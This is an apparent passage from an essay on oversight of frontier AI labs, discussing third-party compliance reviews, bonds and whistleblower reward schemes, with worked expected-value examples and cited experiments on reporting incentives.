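The reviewer's job is already fairly well defined. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own safety rules. By then Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 had committed to such reviews. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

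They also warn that staff may censor themselves in front of reviewers and that reviewers can become a security risk. Their example is a worker at Amazon's cloud business who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One.

A large bond would give the lab a reason to make its promises vague, rewrite them often and choose a lenient reviewer. A public body could set the rules and appoint the reviewer, but that would turn a private arrangement into regulation. Losing the lab's bond would not deter a leader who expected to take control of the lab, or of much more.

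### Paying people to report

Whistleblower rewards use money from outside the company to offset what an employee would forfeit by speaking out. Beri and Baker propose them for AI. They would start from the SEC's rate of 10% to 30% of penalties and go higher if penalties are too small to compensate people who give up lucrative careers. The reward must stay below the penalty, or an employee and the company could stage a violation, pay the fine and split the profit.

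The critic with an expected loss of $1.9 million would need an expected reward of at least $1.4 million, because she already values speaking out at $500,000. If she would receive 20% of any penalty and thinks her report has a 25% chance of leading to one, the penalty would have to be at least $28 million. With a $1 million penalty, her expected reward would be only $50,000.

Experiments suggest that rewards encourage whistleblowing, at least when the stakes are small. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that rewards made people significantly more likely to report and did not greatly weaken the motives that come from caring what others think. In Schmolke and Utikal's *Whistleblowing* (2016), rewards, fines for insiders who kept quiet, and even a simple instruction to report all raised reporting. A lab could give such an instruction at almost no cost.

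Rewards for tips could also help against thieves, because colleagues may notice what security software misses. Suppose a thief is offered $10 million and would lose $20 million in equity and other penalties if caught. At a 30% chance of being caught, his expected loss is $6 million, so he steals. If rewards raised that chance to 50%, his expected loss would equal his gain.

They may be most valuable against a leader, who has to keep everyone quiet. If each of the ten engineers who know about the chief executive's secret training has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If each engineer's chance rises to 20%, that figure rises to 89%. Real colleagues share fears and loyalties, so their decisions would not be independent and the figures would probably be lower.

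Whistleblower rewards are usually a share of the penalty for breaking a law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers break no law. The agency that receives the reports also has to pick out the good ones. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people, and they cite complaints that the programme is badly understaffed. An engineer who expects her report to go unread has little reason to risk her equity, however large the reward.
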